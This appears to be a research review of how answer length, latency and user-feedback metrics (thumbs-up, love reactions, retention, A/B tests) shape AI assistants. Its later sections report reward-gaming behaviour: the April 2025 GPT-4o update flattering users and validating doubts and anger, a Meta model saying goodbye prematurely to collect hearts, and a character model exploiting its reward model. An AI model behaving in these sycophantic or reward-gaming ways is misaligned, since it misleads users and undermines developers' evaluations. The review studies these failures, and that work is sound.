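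These studies are also hard to design. The pilots for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) found that people who can look back at a long text may search it for each answer, so the test measures how well they search rather than how well they understand. Participants who already know the subject may answer from memory, and paid participants who want to finish quickly may write too little to show what they understood.

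Students' conversations with an AI tutor offer less controlled evidence from real use. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) examined 1,718 moments when students in a university course on AI had shown confusion and the tutor had replied. Students were less likely to show understanding, and more likely to express confusion again, after longer replies. They more often showed understanding after replies with an example, comparison or analogy.

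The tutor may write more when the material is harder, which would produce the same pattern even if length did no harm. Silence is also ambiguous, because a student who understood may have left without saying so. Sharmin and colleagues call for controlled experiments before anyone designs tutors around these results. Still, the contrast between examples and word count suggests that a confused student needs a particular kind of addition and may not benefit from a longer reply in general.

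Formatting has been tested even less on people. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students studied reasoning from several models, presented as a debate transcript, as twelve separate attempts with a vote count, or as a graph that linked the steps. They answered 79% to 82% of the comprehension questions correctly in every format, but rated the graph 0.9 points easier than the separate attempts on a five-point scale. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in comprehension. If the result holds, a good layout saves effort without changing what people understand, a benefit that counting correct answers would not measure.

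*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) measured both which messages people preferred from a diet chatbot and how the chatbot affected its users. The original chatbot sent fixed messages, which the researchers had a language model rephrase. Twenty people who compared the two versions preferred the rephrased one about 65% of the time and judged it more natural 72% of the time. The researchers then randomly assigned other people to the original chatbot, the rephrased one, or one that also offered counseling from a language model. The 81 people who finished the seven-week trial showed no consistent benefit from the rephrasing or the counseling in diet, emotional well-being or use of the chatbot.

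Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also changed wording more than length. Still, it tested both the appeal of the text and its effect on people's lives, and showed a clear preference for the text but no visible improvement in the outcome.

### When the extra text is worth having

The case for longer answers is clearest for requests that are open-ended or have several parts, because a short answer may leave something out. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) told three small models to give complete answers in about 200 words. This cut tokens by 45%, but the share of answers a judge model rated incomplete rose from 14.7% to 22.0%. The judge tended to report missing parts where human readers saw none, so the true shares are probably lower.

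A fixed word limit also works badly for some questions. With the same instruction and an added mechanism for stopping early, one model's answer to a math question grew from 183 tokens to 260 because it was already well under the limit. On the main set of questions, this combined method scored 8.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for ordinary answers cut off to save the same number of tokens. A model that plans a short answer can choose what to leave out instead of losing whatever comes last.

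Beginners often need definitions, examples or intermediate steps that an expert would skip. The tutoring data support adding examples, but not every kind of extra text. When the user is known to be a beginner, an assistant could devote more of its answer to one worked example without making the answer longer.

High-stakes instructions need to include their conditions and exceptions. *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models* tested four models on urology questions. The o3-mini model scored lowest on general questions, largely because its terse wording left out qualifying details. Across the study's answers, though, length and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.18), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found essentially no correlation between word count and experts'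 ratings of accuracy or patient safety, although Claude and Gemini wrote over 50% more than ChatGPT.

Longer medical answers can also be less practical. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, paid versions of chatbots wrote longer answers than free ones, with no significant overall difference in quality or in how clearly they told people what to do. However, the paid version of ChatGPT scored 23% for how clearly it told people what to do, compared with 44% for the free version.

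Whether an addition is worthwhile depends on how many readers need it and how much it matters to them. If a note takes ten seconds to read and one reader in 500 needs it, readers spend about 83 minutes in total for each person it helps. That much reading time is hard to justify for a tip on labeling frozen rice, but easily justified for a warning that prevents a dangerous drug interaction. Neither a general preference for longer answers nor a general instruction to be brief accounts for this difference.

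## Measurements of waiting time and cost

Apart from reading time, extra text costs waiting time and money, and both grow with the number of tokens the model writes:

total time ≈ time to first token + tokens ÷ tokens per second

cost ≈ tokens × price per token

Suppose a short answer has 300 tokens and a long one has 900, the model writes 60 tokens a second, and output costs $10 per million tokens. The short answer costs $0.003 and finishes 5 seconds after its first token, while the long one costs $0.009 and takes 15 seconds. The $10 price was the median among models in the upper price range in November 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

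Operators care more about the cost of solving a user's problem than the cost of each answer. If the short answer succeeds 80% of the time and the long one 78%, the cost per success is $0.00375 for the short answer and about $0.0115 for the long one. These figures divide the cost of each answer by its success rate, which assumes that users notice a failure and try again with the same chance of success.

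If the success rates are swapped, so that the long answer succeeds more often, it still costs about three times as much in tokens per success, but a failure usually costs the user more than tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analysis for investors, adds $17 for each failure. In this example, the long answer becomes cheaper overall once a failure costs more than about 23 cents. Counting reading time, at 300 words a minute and $20 an hour, raises the break-even point to about $19.50. A two-point gain in success is therefore easily worth the cost of the extra tokens, but may not be worth the extra reading time.

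Alyosify and colleagues shortened the answers of three small models and measured how well the time formula held. Mistral-7B wrote 23% fewer tokens, and its average time per answer fell 19%, from 10.1 to 8.2 seconds. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 69% fewer tokens, and its average time fell 68%, from 10.8 to 3.5 seconds.

The savings in computing time were smaller when a processor handled many requests together, because each fixed batch had to run until its longest answer was complete. They ranged from 5% to 55% across the three models. Commercial services often start a new request as soon as another finishes, which might recover more of the savings, but the researchers did not test that. An operator's costs may therefore fall by less than a customer's bill when answers get shorter.

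### Paying for earlier answers again

Because earlier answers stay in the conversation, the customer pays for each one when the model writes it and again on every later turn. If every answer has n tokens, a conversation of k turns makes the model reread

n × k(k − 1) ÷ 2

tokens of its own earlier answers. Over ten turns, that comes to 13,500 tokens for 300-token answers and 40,500 for 900-token answers. At $2 per million input tokens, the median in the same price range, rereading adds 2.7 cents to the 3 cents for writing the short answers, and 8.1 cents to the 9 cents for the long ones. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the rereading. Hidden reasoning usually adds nothing to this charge.

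Providers reduce this charge by caching, or storing the results of processing earlier text. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 90% less to read text from the cache and 25% more to store it there, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If each answer goes into the cache the first time the model rereads it, those terms cut the charge for the long answers from 8.1 cents to about 2.7 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input, a discount of 97.5%.

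A short answer can cost more than a long one if the user has to ask again. In the example, two 300-token answers cost $0.0066 including the rereading, which is less than the $0.009 for one long answer, but three cost $0.0108. When the conversation contains a long document, a single follow-up can cancel the saving: rereading 50,000 tokens of earlier text adds $0.01 even at a 90% discount, and the shorter answer saved only $0.006. The user also has to notice what is missing, write another message and wait again.

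The short answers in the Alyosify experiment left out requested information about ten percentage points more often than the originals, according to the judge model. If each additional omission led to one follow-up, that follow-up would have to use as many tokens as 4.6 of the original answers to cancel the savings. This is unlikely in a short chat but quite possible in a long one.

### Text beyond what the question needs

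Excess length is easier to measure when a request clearly needs only a few words. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a test made up of 304 such prompts. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one line of code. The other 60 are empty or unclear messages, such as a row of punctuation marks or the word "help", for which a short question is a sensible reply.

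For each prompt, the researchers cut an answer down to a baseline, the shortest version that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing. A model's excess length is the number of characters it writes beyond the baseline, or zero if it writes fewer. For example, the baseline for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". An answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure, the air pressure and a note on impurities has an excess of 146 characters.

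The researchers took the median excess in each category and averaged the three medians with equal weight. This average ranged from 23 to 1,427 characters across 76 models and settings. The table shows some of these averages, using the result with reasoning off where the researchers tested a model both with and without it.

| Model | Overall excess (characters) | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code |
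|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

Release date correlated only weakly with excess length (0.21 across 57 models). The most concise model dates from 2023, but GPT-5.2 was also among the ten most concise. Models also differed in where they added text. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed close to the baseline on code but wrote much more when a message was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash answered the message "42" by explaining that it is the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle at which rainbows appear and the shirt number of the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

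Borisov and colleagues estimated the cost of excess length by multiplying each model's excess tokens by its output price on December 31, 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest excess cost, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 had the third-lowest excess length but cost an extra $1.39 because its tokens were expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar excess costs, $1.52 and $1.65, although Sonnet's typical excess was about three times as long.

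These amounts are small for a single user. Gemini 2.5 Pro's typical excess of roughly 90 words would take about two seconds to write at 60 tokens a second and 18 seconds to read. A developer whose software handled a million such requests a month would pay about $2,700 for the extra text.

The extra text was also sometimes wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the diameters in its answer showed that Pluto's is smaller.

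YapBench measures excess only against the researchers' view of what is sufficient. A beginner who asks for a command may welcome a sentence explaining it, and the test has no set of prompts for which detail is useful, although Borisov and colleagues plan to add one. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct, reasoning that almost any current model can handle such easy prompts, so a short wrong answer would score well. Because they queried the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant), the same models may be more or less concise in actual products.

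### Hidden reasoning and current prices

YapBench measures the length and cost of only the visible answer, so its cost figures exclude hidden reasoning tokens. Turning on reasoning barely changed the excess length for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, but it roughly halved DeepSeek V3.2's, from 426 to 215 characters, and tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800.

That part of the cost can be much larger. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at five effort settings. OpenAI released this model in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The output tokens below include reasoning and visible text, and the wait is the time until the visible answer begins.

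| Effort | Score | Output tokens, whole test | Time per task | Wait for the answer to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 minutes | 6 seconds |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 minutes | 97 seconds |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 minutes | 200 seconds |

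Going from low to medium effort raised the score by nine points and increased token use by 77%. Going from medium to maximum effort added another five points and tripled token use. The average cost per task rose from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at maximum. Artificial Analysis also recorded a wait of 267 seconds at maximum effort, though speeds vary from one measurement to the next.

The share of waiting time that a shorter visible answer saves depends heavily on the reasoning effort setting. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra writes about 46 tokens a second, so shortening the visible answer from 900 tokens to 300 would reduce the total time from about 25 seconds to 12. At maximum effort, the same change would reduce it from about 220 seconds to 207. At $50 per million output tokens, it would save three cents in both cases. But 200 seconds of reasoning at the model's usual speed uses about 9,000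 tokens, which cost 45 cents. An operator who wants faster, cheaper replies to easy questions may therefore gain more by reducing the reasoning than by shortening the answer.

The dollar figures per task do not represent ordinary chat. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests, including programming, scientific work and business projects in which the model can take up to 500 turns. In such work, input can cost more than output. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra processed 1.68 billion input tokens across the nine tests, about 31 for each output token. Without caching, the input would have cost about six times as much as the output. Much of the input was probably documents and the results of running programs, not the model's own earlier text.

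Price lists alone are a poor guide to these costs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the overall score, and both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but GPT-6 Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that longer answers or more reasoning raise the cost per task even when the price per token stays the same.

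Some providers also charge extra for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. If the standard mode writes 60 tokens a second, a customer could cut the writing time of a 900-token answer from 15 seconds to 6 by paying an extra 3.6 cents. Shortening the answer to 300 tokens in standard mode would cut the time to 5 seconds and save 2.4 cents.

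### Why a slower answer can get a higher rating

Streaming shows the text as the model writes it, so users can start reading sooner, but the full answer takes just as long to arrive. If the first token of each example answer arrives after one second, the short answer finishes after 6 seconds and the long one after 16.

Someone who reads every word in order will hardly notice the 10-second difference, because reading 300 words a minute means taking in about seven tokens a second, far slower than the model writes. The difference matters more to someone who wants to copy the whole answer or is looking for a conclusion at the end. If a program makes ten requests, each needing the complete answer to the one before, the difference grows to 100 seconds.

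*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, April 2026) found that users tended to rate an assistant's answers higher when they waited longer for them. The researchers gave 240 people in the United States three writing or advice tasks and an assistant built on GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began. After that, the text always appeared at 25 tokens a second. At the end, participants rated the answers on several seven-point scales.

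Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness ratings were highest after 9 seconds, at 6.44, compared with 6.19 after 2 seconds. Ratings in the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. The same model wrote all the answers, so the delay seems to have changed people's judgment. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits.

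The effects are small, and the one for usefulness is uncertain. The researchers tested seven ratings, which raises the chance that at least one would differ by luck. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, which thoughtfulness just meets but usefulness, at 0.028, does not. Delay had no significant effect on trust, clarity, relevance or how well the answers met expectations.

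Each participant also experienced only one delay and had no real deadline, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose a slower assistant if they could compare the two. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research on web search in which people preferred the faster page even when the content was identical. The experiment didn't vary the length of the answers either, so its results apply to a pause before an answer, such as one caused by hidden reasoning, and not to the extra time it takes to write a long answer.

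Still, the result fits Scale AI's finding that slower answers were more likely to win votes, and it shows how a rating can rise while the user loses time. Participants sent between five and six prompts on average, and the delay had no significant effect on that number. Compared with the 2-second delay, the 9-second delay therefore added about 40 seconds in total to the time participants waited for answers to begin, and the 20-second delay added about 100 seconds. A reward model normally receives only the text, so this bias is more likely to affect an operator who compares finished versions of a product by their ratings.

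Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some replies, for reasons such as giving people time to reflect. They also warn that an artificial pause can lead users to believe the model did reasoning it didn't do, and recommend telling users about the pauses or letting them control the pace. An operator who relies only on ratings could choose the slower version without intending to mislead anyone.

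## Reactions, engagement and retention in deployed products

A rating given right after an answer doesn't show whether people will keep using an assistant. Companies can find out with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare their behavior over the following days or weeks. Unlike most of the experiments above, these tests involve real users with problems of their own. But companies still have to choose what to measure, and some measures favor the worse version.

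### Worse search results and more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the poor results made the ads more relevant by comparison. The bug therefore looked like a success against the two long-term goals Bing's top executives had set, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

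To explain the result, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches in a month into three factors:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Sessions per user should rise if the product improves, because satisfied people come back. Searches per session should usually fall, because people need fewer attempts to finish a task, but a fall can also mean that they gave up. The number of users in each group can't show whether a better product would attract more people, because the design of the experiment fixes it.

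The number of messages a person sends to an assistant is likewise the number of sessions times the messages per session. Suppose someone starts ten sessions a month and sends two messages in each. A new version gives longer answers that bury the main point, so they now send three messages per session but start only nine sessions. Total messages rise from 20 to 27 even though the person comes back less often, so an operator would release the new version if it counted messages but reject it if it counted sessions.

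### Longer conversations in a social app

People who use a chatbot for entertainment may want a long conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested this on Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They measured conversation length by the number of messages a user sent per session, not by the length of the bot's replies.

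The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to show. The researchers trained three reward models on users' past behavior. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether the user would do both. Over 30 days, they compared these three versions with the same chatbot without a reward model, giving each version to a separate group of new users.

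| What the reward model predicted | Messages per session | Requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three reward models raised both conversation length and retention, but the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, by 12.1% compared with 30.3% for the best model. An operator who chose among the three by conversation length would still have improved retention, but by less than half as much as with the best model. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 30.3% is fairly reliable, but the difference between 30.3% and the third model's 24.7% could easily be due to chance.

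Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the rated replies received four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars increased it by 9% to 10%. Avoiding bad replies apparently did more to lengthen these users' conversations than earning the top rating.

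Retention comparisons can also depend on when retention is measured. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports later tests on the same app. One of the models tested, Vicuna, initially kept fewer new users than a system that picked at random among three models for each reply, but it then lost its remaining users more slowly. A short test would therefore have made Vicuna look worse than a longer one would.

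Better replies also required more computation and longer waits. When Irvine and colleagues had the chatbot write 16 candidates instead of four, messages per session rose by almost 14%, but each doubling of the number of candidates doubled the computation required. An artificial delay of one second reduced messages per session by 3%, and a two-second delay reduced them by 6%. The researchers kept four candidates as a compromise. Kohavi and colleagues cite research from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds hurt revenue and user experience.

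Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found higher ratings after a delay. The results may differ because people expect quicker replies when chatting with a fictional character than when seeking help with writing.

### Training on love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model for its assistant, Meta AI, on "love" reactions. Users press and hold a reply to leave this heart emoji, and about one reply in a thousand receives one.

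To choose a signal, the researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for differences such as the number of messages each user sent on the first day. When the share of replies with a love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. With a baseline retention rate of 50%, 8% higher odds correspond to a rate of 51.9%.

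This correlation may have a common cause, since people who like the assistant may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to predict love reactions and used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the assistant. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. Meta had not trained those versions to collect love reactions, so the correlation might not hold for a model trained to do so.

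The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The training reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, but gave predicted love a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users in a live test.

| Weight on predicted love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per reply | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
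| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Length of replies | baseline | +1% | −2% |

Love reactions rose as the reward model had predicted. The 28% increase is well beyond what chance would produce, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and that calculation assumes every prompt is independent, although one user may have sent many.

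The helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points, or 16%, in the version with the highest love weight. The percentage is hard to interpret because reward-model scores have no natural zero, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.25 points higher than another should be preferred about 56% of the time. The loss of helpfulness was therefore noticeable but moderate, at least as judged by a model trained on expert raters' choices.

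The word "bye" spread because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average reply to receive one. The version with the highest love weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both love-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a question such as whether the user needed more help. A farewell gets in the way of a user who hasn't finished. It could also inflate the number of hearts per reply if conversations end sooner and users leave the same number of hearts.

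Most of the visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful. Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

Length played almost no part in this. The researchers had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). The test shows that reactions and judged helpfulness can diverge while length stays nearly constant, but it is not evidence about longer answers.

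The effect on retention is also unknown, because Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the trained versions and name optimization for retention as future work. Based on their figures, any benefit from the extra hearts would probably be tiny. A 28% increase from a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points. If a 10-point increase really caused 8% higher odds of retention, this one would raise the odds by about 0.02%. The premature goodbyes and the missing questions could easily have a larger effect in either direction.

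### Engagement with AI characters

Meta measured engagement directly in a second project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with the model then in use in a seven-day A/B test.

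The tests measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement per person, counting only people who were active at all. Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 users send 50 messages each and another 50 send five each, for an average of 27.5. If ten of the light users stop, the average among those who remain rises to 30. Breadth would fall, so the two measures together are more informative than depth alone.

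Seven of the eight versions raised both measures. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%.

Before the test, reward models scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, while successful versions typically won 50% to 65%. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably, which resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again.

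Emoji may have contributed to the failure. Their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the researchers reduced it afterward because heavy use made replies seem formulaic. But version 11 also used many emoji, and it had one of the largest gains in depth. Users may have tired of them, or something else may have gone wrong in version 12. The tests can't show which, because each new version changed the data, the reward models and the training together. Versions 9 and 10 also added image generation, which increased breadth by 1.7% when it first appeared.

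These tests provide little evidence about long answers, since the average reply stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens. A week is also too short to show whether people will still be using the characters a few months later.

### How reactions can reward long replies and emoji

The same project offers an explanation of how thumbs-up data can favor length. Meta trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these reactions therefore favors wordy replies over clarifying questions.

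Suppose a user asks whether leftover rice is safe to freeze, and the assistant asks how long it has been out of the fridge. The user says 20 minutes, gets a short answer and gives it a thumbs-up. The data contains a positive reaction to the short answer but none to the question that made it possible. Training on such data would encourage the assistant to skip the question and write one long reply covering every possibility, such as rice left out for an hour, overnight or in a hot car.

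Thumbs-up data had other problems, similar to those of love reactions. Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Predictions of a thumbs-up also depended heavily on the type of conversation and how satisfied the user already seemed, not just on the latest reply. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used the thumbs-up predictor only as one of the scores for choosing generated replies for later training.

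The researchers also tried to stop the spread of emoji by removing them from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. Nie and colleagues attribute this rise to emoji in the earlier messages of each conversation, since language models tend to copy the style of the preceding text.

Copying explains why the model used emoji at all, but it is less clear why their use more than doubled during training. The reward model may also have favored a cheerful tone that tended to come with emoji. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop training from making it more common. Meta now also edits its training conversations and tracks length, formatting and emoji after each stage.

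### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of misleading user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, which reached all users on April 25, caused the model to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

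The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks users' reactions probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company still considers the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

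Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked a small number of users' reactions, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the required evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

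*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes from it, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that the company had overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team had raised concerns, but A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds, from the same reporting, that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. The version OpenAI favored, known internally as "HH", had done well because people returned to it more often.

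In this case, both return visits and thumbs-up ratings favored a version that the company soon withdrew. Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as a metric because they assumed that satisfied users come back. That assumption is reasonable for a search engine, which people mostly use to find something and then leave. But people may also return to an assistant because it agrees with them, and a return rate doesn't show whether they came back for that or for good advice.

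These accounts don't say how much return visits increased, and the test could not show whether the increase would have lasted. In its first statement, reposted on its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update might have raised retention for months, or users might have grown tired of the flattery. OpenAI doesn't mention answer length in its explanation, so the case is evidence only about reactions and return rates.

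*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that if a company releases only the versions that improve its chosen metric, usually retention, its assistant will gradually become better at retaining users, whether or not it becomes more helpful. The post acknowledges that a provider could track accuracy or helpfulness instead. That costs more, because software records return visits automatically, while a person or another system has to check whether an answer was right.

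The argument is weaker if companies sometimes put other evidence ahead of the metric. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to add evaluations for sycophancy. The same approach could work for length. A company could hold back a new version if testers found its answers tedious to read, even if thumbs-up ratings rose.

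### Changes to length and formatting in 2026

OpenAI has since presented shorter and plainer answers as an improvement. In May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT and described its answers as "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance" (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade*, 2026). The answers were also meant to have less unnecessary formatting, fewer emoji and fewer follow-up questions.

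About three weeks later, on May 28, OpenAI announced another update to the same model, promising "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

A later update concerned repetition across a conversation. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the user asks a follow-up question about the weather at 5:30, and the assistant updates its recommendation without repeating the whole forecast. Leaving out text the user has already read is one of the safer ways to shorten an answer, because the information is still on the screen.

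These changes show that at least one major operator regards excess length and formatting as defects, but not whether complaints, usage data or computing costs prompted the changes. Comparing retention before and after the updates wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the updates also changed other things. For instance, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer factual errors than its predecessor, and that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer still. Comparing message counts would be even less reliable, because people have less reason to reply to an answer that doesn't end with a question.

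### Tests of formatting and return visits

A test at Alibaba comes closer to measuring how the form of an answer affects retention. *SkillChain* (Hu, Xu et al., 2026) describes a shopping assistant that responds to photos, for example by finding a product, suggesting a style or identifying a plant. For each kind of request, the assistant follows written rules about what to say, which tools to use and how to combine text with product cards. The researchers built a system that finds recurring faults in the answers and revises the rules to correct them.

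The researchers compared the revised rules with the earlier ones in a one-week A/B test, with about 80,000 daily users in the group that got the revised rules. The share of answers that people read to the end rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the average time spent rose by 2.9 seconds. The researchers followed the users for another week to observe a full seven-day return period for everyone. The return rate rose by 1.6 points.

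The new rules clearly brought some people back, but the test can't show which change was responsible. In the company's offline evaluations, the revised rules improved product card layout, content quality and tool choice all at once. The increase in complete readings is also ambiguous, because people are more likely to finish an answer if it is better or shorter.

None of these published tests changes only the length or formatting of answers and then measures retention. Companies may well have run such tests privately, since they already have the users and the software. Formatting would be easier to isolate than length, because an operator could show everyone the same words but display headings, bold text and lists to only half the users. Shortening an answer usually removes some content. An operator could still instruct the model to be brief for one group of users and measure the combined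 effect of less text and less information, which is what matters for a product decision.

Such a test needs many users if the effect is small. If half of all users normally stay for a month, a company would need about 39,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a change of 0.2 points, it would need about a million per version. The largest assistants have enough users for either test, but a university research group would almost certainly need a company's cooperation.

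## Experiments that remove the reward for length

An operator that can't run tests of that size can try to remove the preference for length before the assistant learns it. Researchers have tried changing the comparisons used to train the reward model, the model's design, its scores after training, and the reward the assistant receives for each answer.

### Pairs that separate length from content

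Length and content usually vary together in ordinary comparison data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) made pairs of responses that vary one and hold the other roughly constant.

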